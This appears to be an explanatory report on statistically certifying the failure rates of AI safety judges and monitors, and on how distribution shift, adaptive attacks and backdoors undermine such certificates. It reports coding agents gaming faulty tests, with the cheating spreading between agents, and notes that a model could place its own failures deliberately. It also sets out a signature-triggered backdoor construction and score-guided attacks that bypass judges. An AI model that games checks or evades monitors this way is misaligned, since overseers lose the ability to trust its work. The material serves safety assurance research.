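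That is the lowest failure rate the bound could certify for this adapter with 792 examples, even if it made no errors. The actual minimum is slightly higher, because the full accounting also includes the random seed, a marker for the file format and a record of the chosen settings. Held-out testing with 792 examples and no failures certifies a failure rate of 0.4%. To certify a 1% failure rate, an 80-bit adapter needs about 7,050 error-free examples, while held-out testing needs 299. For 0.1%, they need about 72,000 and 2,995 respectively.

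The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard did make errors on Egida, and its certificate there is 38.2%. Errors on the sample raise the certificate directly, and they also widen the margin, which then grows roughly with the square root of the penalty. The same judge erred on 28 (14.3%) of the 196 examples that Lamb and colleagues had kept for testing. They had not used these examples to train the judge or choose its settings, so the Clopper-Pearson formula applies. It gives a bound of about 19%, half the certificate's figure, from a quarter as many examples.

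In an appendix, Lamb and colleagues compare the two kinds of bound more systematically. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, computed a held-out bound on that part, and compared it with a compression bound computed on all the data. The compression bound was better when they held out very little, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became better once they held out only about 80 labelled examples on Egida (around 10% of the training data), 130 on OpenAI Moderation (also around 10%) and 290 on Aegis (around 1%). On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other throughout.

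A test set can also certify the more accurate judge that must be given up to get a compression certificate. Qwen3Guard 8B with LoRA-GT has a certified error bound of 16.9% on BeaverTails. With standard LoRA, the same model errs on 14.1% of the 33,396 test examples, which supports a held-out bound of about 14.6%, even after correcting for Lamb and colleagues reporting the best of six LoRA settings.

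### A model trained by reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) certifies a model that writes whole solutions, whereas a judge only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe". In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and the translation of questions into database queries. The certificate is a lower bound on accuracy, which is equivalent to an upper bound on the failure rate.

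The model chooses its words at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore needed a bound that covers both the draw of the problems and the randomness in the answers. They used the Gumbel-max trick, which adds an independent random number to the score of each possible next token and picks the highest total. With random numbers from the right distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The answer becomes a fixed function of the problem, the model and the random numbers. Since the random numbers come from the same distribution for every model, the union bound over descriptions works as before. For a model that takes C bits to describe, tested on m training problems with k answers each,

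true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √( ( C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ) ) / (2m) ).

Under this formula, with 500,000 problems and a penalty of ten percentage points, the description length C can be at most about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, even with unlimited answers per problem. The blog post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (ddkang) gives the limit as "a few kilobytes" and notes that the smallest standard LoRA adapter for a model of this size is more than 500 times too large.

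Training such a small adapter directly by reinforcement learning works poorly, because a single pass-or-fail signal per answer carries little information. The bound depends only on the final model, though, so Zhu and colleagues were free to use a large adapter along the way:

1. They trained a teacher, the base model with a large LoRA adapter, by reinforcement learning.
2. They trained a student, the same base model with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers, to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token.
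3. They rounded the student's numbers to five levels and compressed the result.

The compressed adapters took 3,426 to 7,987 bits, all under one kilobyte. The descriptions were especially short for programming and general knowledge because more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to the same value near zero. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the teacher and trained the small adapter directly, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

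The certified accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The formula reproduces the first gap. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training problems with 64 answers each, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. With their description lengths, the total penalty is 10.9 points for mathematics, 8.3 for general knowledge, 7.7 for programming and 6.0 for database queries, where they had 2.5 million problems instead of about half a million.

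All these certificates cover the compressed student rather than the more accurate teacher. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so a company that wants to cite the certificate must deploy the student and accept its lower accuracy. In three of the four domains, distillation and rounding lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points, in addition to the gap between the student's accuracy and its bound. Zhu and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that such short descriptions preserve performance in models far larger than 4 billion parameters, and frontier developers would face that problem immediately.

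### Certifying an unmodified model through a surrogate

A company may not want to replace its best judge with a compressed one. In February 2026, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, showed how to certify a model without changing it. Call the company's judge f. The company also trains a simpler judge h, the surrogate, for which it can compute a good certificate. Whenever f gives a wrong verdict, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

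R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f and h disagree ].

The company can bound how often the two judges disagree without knowing the right answers. It can run both on a fresh random sample of unlabelled actions, count the disagreements and apply the Clopper-Pearson formula to the count. The bound does not depend on the size or design of f.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on standard image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small photographs (CIFAR-10). They certified the surrogates in several ways, with these results at 99% confidence:

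| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the unmodified model | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound using a surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| Bound using a compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound using a PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |

Earlier bounds that also apply to unmodified networks gave 87% or worse on MNIST, so this is a large improvement. But the certificates are still several times the actual error, because the bound on the target model is the bound on its compressed surrogate plus a term for their disagreements. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate errs on about 15% of test images and has a certificate of about 20%, and its disagreements with the much better target add another 15 points. So the target always gets a worse certificate than the surrogate, even though it is more accurate. A direct test with 10,000 labelled images, the usual size of the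 CIFAR-10 test set, would certify the target at about 6.4%.

The best surrogate bound also depends on held-out labels. Bazinet and colleagues trained that surrogate on a random subset of the labelled data and tested it on the rest, so its certificate is an ordinary held-out bound. A company with those labels could instead have kept them out of f's training and tested f on them directly.

Disagreement bounds look more useful for a safety case when a certified model changes. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models with versions rounded to 4 bits per parameter, and bounded the disagreement at about 2%. The coding-agent company could do the same when it updates its judge, without having an expert label more actions. The old judge got 3 of 1,000 actions wrong, which gave an upper bound of 0.77% on its error rate. If the updated judge agrees with the old one on all of about 1,300 fresh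 unlabelled actions, the disagreement rate is below 0.23%. The two bounds add up to 1%, so the company can still claim an error rate of at most 1%. The confidence falls to 90%, because each bound has a 5% chance of being false.

### Are they test-set bounds in disguise?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes bounds add much to ordinary testing. For many of the tightest neural network results, researchers split the data in two. They train a network on one part and center the prior on it, then use the other part to train the posterior and compute the bound. To keep the divergence small, they keep the posterior almost identical to the prior. The bound then mostly reflects how well a network trained on one part of the data does on the other, which is what a held-out test measures. Picard-Weibel and colleagues recomputed 14 published cases as plain test-set bounds, and the test-set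 bound was better in 13.

Their main theorem shows that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable certificate depends only on how much prior probability falls on models with each level of error on the sample. The developer must therefore choose a prior that favors good models before seeing the data. In one of their examples, certifying a 1.5% error on 60,000 images of digits with a common PAC-Bayes bound requires a prior that gives a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to models with less than 1.65% error. That probability is small, but it leaves only about 37 bits to learn. A model that guessed every digit at random would do that well with a probability below 10^(−50,000).

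The PAC-Bayes surrogates of Bazinet and colleagues fit this description. They first trained the CIFAR-10 surrogate on 60% or 70% of the training set. The posterior then moved so little that the KL divergence was 1.6 nats, or about two bits. They report that their compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 improved only marginally, if at all, after its initial training.

The judges of Lamb and colleagues and the students of Zhu and colleagues differ in that their priors use none of the certification sample. Picard-Weibel and colleagues discuss the similar compression priors of Lotfi and colleagues separately. They accept that those bounds are tight, but attribute this to the idea that compressible models generalize well rather than to PAC-Bayes itself. Their point about the prior still applies, since an 80-bit adapter can produce a useful safety judge only because the base model was already one. The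 certificate covers the errors of the whole judge, so this does not weaken it, but it means the method works best for small adjustments to a model that is already good at the task.

### What a safety-case reviewer gains

Lamb and colleagues give several reasons to prefer training-data bounds. These reasons can also serve as replies to this objection, but some matter more than others to someone reviewing a safety case.

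PAC-Bayes and compression bounds need no held-out labels, which helps a developer who wants to train on all 800 of its labelled examples. But the proponents' own comparison shows that held-out bounds become about as tight once the developer sets aside about 80 examples. A safety case that aims to show a failure rate of 1% or less needs hundreds or thousands of labels under any method, and compression needs over 20 times as many as held-out testing, even for an 80-bit adapter. A reviewer should therefore give this advantage little weight, except for a small developer who needs only a rough bound. Such a developer could also compute both bounds at 97.5% confidence and cite the lower one.

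**Selection after seeing the data.** The compression bound holds for all describable models at once, so a developer can try many settings, look at every result and keep the best. If the settings are not already part of the description, recording the choice among 1,000 of them adds at most 10 bits. A reviewer can therefore ignore the search and count the bits of the final adapter, whereas a reused test set is good evidence only with a complete log of how the developer used it. The bound for an 80-bit adapter needs about as many examples as a test set that the developer has already used to answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The compression bound is better when the developer has used the test set more than that, or cannot say how often, but a fresh sealed test set is better than either.

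The reviewer must check that the developer fixed the decoder, including the base model, without using the sample. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their public benchmarks being in the base models' training data, but an outsider would find it hard to rule this out for a model whose training data are secret. If the developer used the sample to choose the judge's instructions, those count toward the description too. The training data must also be a random sample of the cases the judge will evaluate. Developers often add extra harmful examples to training data, which can improve a judge but invalidates this certificate. With a held-out bound, only the test data have to be representative, and an auditor can collect those independently.

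**Insight into which adaptations generalize.** Lamb and colleagues point out that a held-out bound depends only on the number of tests and errors, so it can't explain why a model does well. In 39 of 40 cases in their results, the adapter types ranked in the same order by description length as by certificate. Much of this agreement is expected, however, because the certificate is calculated partly from the description length. Standard LoRA had the longest descriptions and vacuous certificates, yet it made the fewest test errors for every judge on every dataset.

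Choosing by certificate can even select the worse judge. On Egida, Lamb and colleagues selected settings for the smaller Llama Guard once by certificate and once by error on a 10% validation set. The settings chosen by certificate gave a better bound (39.4% against 56.8%) but a higher test error (20.4% against 16.8%). A reviewer should not take a vacuous compression bound as a sign that a judge generalizes badly, or prefer one judge to another because its description is shorter.

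## What happens when deployment inputs differ from the certified ones?

Held-out and compression bounds both cover only the mix of actions from which the company drew its sample. If the mix changes, the judge may fail more often than the certified rate, even if little of the traffic is new. For example, if the certified rate is 0.1% and new kinds of action make up 2% of traffic, the failure rate could be as high as about 2.1%. Statistical methods can correct for some changes and detect others, but they need further assumptions or a steady supply of correct labels.

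### What has to stay the same

Lamb and colleagues require four things to stay the same between certifying their safety judges and using them: the monitored model, its decoding settings (which govern how it picks each word), its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts. They also assume a fixed rule for labelling outputs safe or unsafe. For a coding agent, the tools must also stay the same, because they determine which actions it can take.

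| What must stay fixed | Example of a change | How common in a frontier deployment |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Customers bring a new kind of project | Constant, and nobody announces it |
| System prompt | A developer adds a sentence about how the agent's work gets accepted | Routine |
| Tools | The agent gains access to cloud servers | Routine |
| Monitored model | The supplier releases a new version | Every few months |
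| Decoding settings | A user chooses a higher reasoning effort | Routine where users can choose, otherwise rare |
| Labelling rule | After an incident, deleting log files counts as harmful | Occasional |

These conditions limit how deployment inputs can differ from the sample, but the sample itself can include any kind of input. A certificate can therefore cover jailbreak attempts if they are as common in deployment as in the sample, though attackers who adapt to the judge will change that mix.

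New user tasks alone can invalidate a guarantee. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations. The test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that the agent's tools return. Gao used 100 cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, then kept the model, code and thresholds fixed and tried 75 cases with different user tasks. Two of the monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the new cases. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, a false-alarm rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

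### Two bounds for a changed mix

Let P be the distribution of labelled actions in the sample and Q the distribution in use, and let R_P and R_Q be the judge's failure rates on them. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. The actions on which the judge fails form one such set, so

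R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q).

Another bound uses the density ratio, which is how many times as common an action is in use as in the sample. If no action is more than M times as common, the judge's failures taken together are at most M times as common too:

R_Q ≤ M · R_P.

Suppose the company has certified a failure rate of 0.1% and then gives the agent a tool for managing cloud servers. Actions with the new tool make up 2% of traffic, and the rest is as before. The judge fails on at most 0.1% of the other 98%, but it could fail on every action with the new tool. The failure rate can reach 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%, and the total variation bound gives the same figure. The new actions never occurred in the sample, so M is infinite and the density ratio bound is useless.

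The density ratio bound works better when familiar actions become more common. If database commands go from 0.5% of actions to 2.5% and nothing else changes, M is 5, so the failure rate is at most 0.5%. The total variation distance is again 0.02, so the bound based on it stays at 2.1%.

A tighter certificate hardly helps against new traffic. In the cloud-server example, certifying 0.01% instead of 0.1% takes ten times as many tests but lowers the worst case only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Checking the new actions directly takes far fewer tests. If experts label 59 random actions that use the new tool and the judge gets them all right, it fails on at most 5% of such actions, and the overall bound falls to about 0.2%. Combining the two bounds lowers the confidence to 90%.

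The company cannot calculate TV or M directly from its logs, because there are too many possible actions to compare their frequencies. It can instead train a classifier to tell recent actions from tested ones, which requires no safety labels. No classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time on equal numbers of each. So if a classifier is right 60% of the time on fresh examples, TV is about 20% or more. But a classifier that does no better than chance does not show that TV is zero, because a better one might succeed, so the company needs another argument to claim that the mix of actions has not changed.

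The same formula covers a change in the labelling rule. If the company redefines "harmful" in a way that flips the labels of 1% of actions, the failure rate can rise by up to one percentage point even though the traffic is the same.

### Dependence between the steps of a session

Dependence between actions can cause trouble even when the mix of actions is exactly as certified. When a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, each step depends on the last. Over many sessions, this dependence doesn't change the judge's average error rate per action, but it does affect how the errors cluster, and so how many sessions contain at least one.

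If the judge errs on each of n steps with probability p, the probability of at least one error is between p and np. It is near p if the errors all fall in the same few sessions and near np if two errors almost never fall in the same session. If errors are independent across steps, it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In Gao's example, a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40.1% over ten independent steps. For a judge with an error rate of 0.1% and sessions of 200 actions, the share of sessions with an error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and would be 18% if errors were independent. Labelling more single actions drawn from different sessions does not narrow this range.

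The company can instead certify whole sessions by sampling them at random and counting those with any error. To certify that at most 0.1% of sessions contain an error, it needs 2,995 error-free sessions, however many actions each one contains. Independent sessions or tasks can be scarce. In a test with customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent groups of harmless runs for setting the alarm threshold. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 59 such groups, so he did not set a threshold.

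Gao also notes that exchangeability without independence is not enough for a bound at a stated confidence level. Suppose the test environment loads one of two configuration files at random, and the judge gets every action right under one file and every action wrong under the other. The test results are exchangeable, since reordering them changes nothing, but 1,000 correct verdicts in a row show only which file the environment loaded.

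Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the whole-session approach to text as a model writes it. Another model scores the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take n safe sequences and find the share r that would set off an alarm at any step. They then choose the highest threshold for which

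n/(n + 1) · r + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next sequence is a false alarm. This method, conformal risk control, works however the steps within a sequence depend on one another, provided that whole sequences are exchangeable with those in use. Its guarantee is an average over calibration samples. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that holds at a chosen confidence level.

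Both versions kept false alarms within the limit in the experiments, but detection varied. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset with a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, scored by the general-purpose judge Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as the score it uses. They add that a single threshold doesn't account for scores that tend to rise or fall during a sequence.

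### Agents that copy one another

Vaid found that cheating can spread between agents, so a cheating rate measured on agents working alone may not hold in a group. The experiments used programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

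Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results:

| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |

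Four of the 60 agents working alone cheated. Treating these as independent runs, an evaluator could certify a cheating rate of at most 15%, but the rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat. Part of the difference came from the wording of the instructions. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

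Cheating rates also changed over time. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see six neighbors' unlabeled code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures do not predict how often a company's own agents would cheat.

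Less controlled settings provide similar evidence. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found a flaw in the program grading their mathematical proofs. The exploit spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. The influence of other agents is harder to isolate in OpenAI's July incident because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, agents probably found the unauthorized message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

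Spreading misconduct can also raise the failure rate of a judge that has not changed. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and the judge misses a fifth of the harmful actions but makes no other errors. Its failure rate is 0.02%. If misconduct spreads until 30% of actions are harmful, the failure rate rises to 6%. The share of harmful actions and the failure rate have both increased by a factor of 300, which the density ratio bound allows.

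### When blocking changes what comes next

The judge can change the mix of inputs by blocking commands, because an agent whose command is blocked may give up, ask the user or try another route. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that records made without blocking are not enough to predict which of these will happen. Ray constructs two systems that have the same judge accuracy and behave the same when nothing is blocked, but after a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

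Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo tasks with and without a judge. Without one, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. With a strict judge, they succeeded in 4, but the judge stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge stopped 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was in place. The lenient judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place. Ray attributes the additional attacks to how blocking changed what the agent did next. A company should therefore draw its certification sample from sessions in which the judge is already blocking actions.

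Ray's certificate uses conformal risk control to limit how often the judge misses harmful actions. It assumes that the harmful actions in the calibration sample are exchangeable with those met in deployment. Ray tested it on 23 judges with 35 harmful instructions, using half for calibration and half for testing. At a target of 5% misses, the only threshold that qualified for any judge was the one that blocks everything, because with n = 17 or 18 harmful calibration examples, the formula's 1/(n + 1) term alone is more than 5%. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

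Longer sessions require more calibration data. To keep the risk of an unsafe session below δ over H steps, Ray allows each step a miss rate of δ/H. For a 5% risk over 200 steps, that is 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 harmful calibration examples. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing by H and reduces the minimum to 19 sessions. However, it assumes that calibration sessions are exchangeable with deployment sessions, and blocking can break that assumption.

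### Correcting for a known or gradual change

Conformal prediction replaces the judge's single verdict with a set of possible labels. If the set contains both "harmless" and "harmful", a person decides. To build the sets, the company scores how badly each label fits an action and records the scores of the correct labels for, say, 99 calibration actions. If the next action is exchangeable with these, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five worst. The judge leaves out every label whose score would rank among the five worst, so its set contains the correct label 95% of the time.

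*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reviews weighted conformal prediction, an extension by Ryan Tibshirani and others for data whose mix has changed. It weights each calibration action by its density ratio, so a command that has become five times as common counts five times as much. The method assumes that the company knows the ratios, or can estimate them well, and that the correct label for any action has not changed. It cannot correct for actions that never occurred in the calibration sample. If the ratios are wrong, the guarantee may fail even if the mix never changed.

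Barber and colleagues' own method does not need the ratios. The company fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration action, typically giving more weight to recent ones. If the actions are independent, the loss in coverage compared with exchangeable data is at most

2 · Σ w_i TV_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where TV_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration action i and the next action. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that fixed weights cost no coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to the kind of thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues and Ray use.

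The new assumption is that the weighted distances are small, and Barber and colleagues say the result is meaningless if they are not. Suppose the mix moves by 0.0001 in total variation with each labelled action, and each weight is 99% of the next. The weights then amount to about 100 actions' worth of data, and the loss is at most two percentage points, so a 95% guarantee becomes 93%. But certifying a failure rate near 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions' worth of data, and with weights that decline slowly enough to provide it, the possible loss grows to nearly 60 percentage points. Barber and colleagues show that the bound can use the distances between the scores, which are often much smaller than the distances between the actions themselves. Even so, the rarer the failures the company wants to certify, the longer the mix has to stay nearly constant.

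Online recalibration requires no assumption about how the data change. In a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, which Barber and colleagues also describe, the judge's label sets grow after an error and shrink slightly after a correct result. The share of errors approaches the target only as an average over a long period, so a judge could meet a 1% target for the year and still err on every action for three days. The method also needs the correct label soon after each prediction. Someone may notice a deleted database within minutes, but a subtle security flaw that the judge missed may take months to discover.

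### Alarms for changes that nobody predicted

A company that cannot describe a change in advance can still watch for its effects. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable because, repeated daily, it will eventually give a false alarm. Anytime-valid methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the company keeps watching.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a monitoring method by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas. The monitor computes an upper bound on the failure rate before deployment and, each day, a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment began. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. To reduce the number of expert labels needed, an AI model labels most of the data, and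 experts label a small random sample to estimate the AI labels' average error. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the AI labels are, but the company needs some new expert labels every day.

The guarantee does not limit how long a real problem can go unnoticed. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% for 100 days and then jumps to 2.1%, and the company tolerates an increase of 0.5 percentage points. The average failure rate since deployment does not pass 0.6% until the 34th day after the jump. The alarm will come even later, because the company can only estimate the failure rates.

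*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting scheme to monitor for changes in the data. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on how unusual each new labelled example will be compared with earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, no strategy makes money on average, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at 20 dollars. *WATCH* also adds weights so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the inputs without raising an alarm.

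A further bet on the inputs alone helps to find the cause. Suppose a hospital's model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become much older, the inputs have changed. If a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children, the inputs look the same but the correct predictions differ. These methods have their own technical conditions, which are easy to overlook. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of their paper omitted a key assumption from the theory, though they say the practical and experimental claims are unaffected.

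### Expiry and recertification

A company can also let each certificate expire and compute a new one. If the judge has not changed, this takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution, according to Lamb and colleagues. Because the judge was finished before the company drew this sample, the sample works as an ordinary held-out test, and the new certificate does not need a penalty for description length.

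Repeated certificates, like repeated attempts at a sealed test, each need a higher confidence level. If the company issues one every month and wants to keep the risk of issuing any false certificate during the year at 5%, certifying an error rate below 0.1% takes about 5,500 error-free tests a month instead of 3,000. At one minute per label, that is about 1,100 hours of expert work a year.

Each certificate still depends on the coming month resembling the sample. An expiry date limits how long a gradual change in user requests can build up, but it does not help if the agent gets a new tool the day after certification. The company should therefore also end a certificate whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the labelling rule. If it makes such changes weekly, it needs 52 certificates a year, each with about 6,900 error-free tests, which is enough work for three full-time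 experts. It can reduce this work by releasing several changes together, or by labelling only the kinds of action that a change affects, as with the 59 cloud-server actions. The second option requires evidence that the rest of the traffic has stayed the same.

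## What if an attacker or the model itself determines where failures occur?

A certificate limits how often a model fails on random inputs, but not on inputs an attacker picks to make it fail. A capable model could also choose to fail only where failure does the most damage, or only when nobody is testing it. Random audits of real traffic can still give a valid estimate of the average failure rate in these cases, but a low average does not rule out a rare, deliberate failure.

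### Random tries and deliberate search

Suppose that the judge watching the coding agent misses one in 10,000 random harmful commands. Someone who submits 10,000 of them, each chosen independently, gets at least one past the judge with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Even this figure is not an upper limit, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. Suppose that a command has 14 yes-or-no features and the judge misses it only if all 14 are set the right way. Random commands succeed about once in 16,000 tries (2^14 = 16,384). If the judge also reports a suspicion score that falls a little with each right setting, its failure rate stays the same, but an attacker can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that lower the score, and succeed within 15 tries.

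A certificate is an average-case claim about the share of failures among inputs from some distribution. A worst-case claim covers every input in a set, for example "no command of up to 1,000 characters gets past the judge". A single command that gets past the judge makes the worst-case claim false but hardly affects the average. An attacker who finds that command can send it repeatedly. The inputs then have almost nothing in common with the test sample, so their total variation distance from it is close to 1, and the bound for a changed mix allows a failure rate of 100%. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, likewise states that average-case arguments give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

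### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defense on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defenses against attackers who had ample computing power and could adapt to each defense. The defenses targeted jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful answers, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

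Two of the defenses against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A held-out bound computed on the fixed attacks could have been correct for those attacks but nearly a hundred times too low for the adaptive ones.

The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest attack's success rate, averaged over several defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model. On another, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. But some of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, so a good record against fixed attacks is also a poor guide for choosing a defense.

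*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI-driven attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checks each response before the user sees it. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three, which would give a failure rate of at most 0.02%, does not apply here because each attack built on the ones before it and a different attacker might have done better. The filter's code is a better reason for confidence because engineers can read it and work out what it would let through.

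### A trigger that testing cannot find

An attacker who controls training can hide a failure so well that no feasible amount of testing will find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for any classifier in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The coding-agent company would face the same risk if it bought its judge from a supplier.

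The construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which lets its owner compute a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. A malicious supplier could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an honest judge and generates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a small component that contains the public key. The component reads one part of each command as a message and another part as a possible signature.
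3. If the signature is invalid, the component does nothing and the honest judge decides.
4. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the judge and approves the command.

Anyone with the secret key can then get a harmful command approved by changing a small part of it. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one command on which the altered judge differs from the unaltered one. If a random string has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being a valid signature, a trillion random tests would have less than a 1 in 10^26 chance of finding the trigger. Choosing the tests cleverly does not help, because any efficient way of finding the trigger would also break the signature scheme.

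The theorem assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the tester has realistic limits on computing time, and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. Under these assumptions, the altered judge has practically the same failure rate on random commands as the honest one. Any certificate for the honest judge is therefore also true of the altered one, but it offers no protection against someone with the key. Compression bounds do not help either. An 80-bit adapter is too short to hold a public key, which usually has at least 256 bits, but the trigger could be in the base model, whose bits the bound does not count.

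A reviewer who can read the weights might notice the added component. But for simpler networks with a single hidden layer of random features, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that someone with all the weights and training data cannot detect. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This proof requires stronger assumptions about particular mathematical problems, and it does not cover networks that are trained further after their random start, as language models are.

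Later work narrows the threat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. If ordinary training can install a trigger rule from such examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. These attackers therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. The defender still needs representative examples of inputs that set off the trigger, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct labels follow a suitable mathematical pattern. It is unclear whether the difference between harmful and harmless commands has such a pattern.

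None of this suggests that such backdoors are common. But to rule one out, a safety case must rely on evidence about who trained the model, what access they had and where the random numbers came from.

### Errors that the model places itself

The model itself can also be the adversary. UK AISI's alignment team notes that guarantees from learning theory are usually for a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Standard theory treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur.

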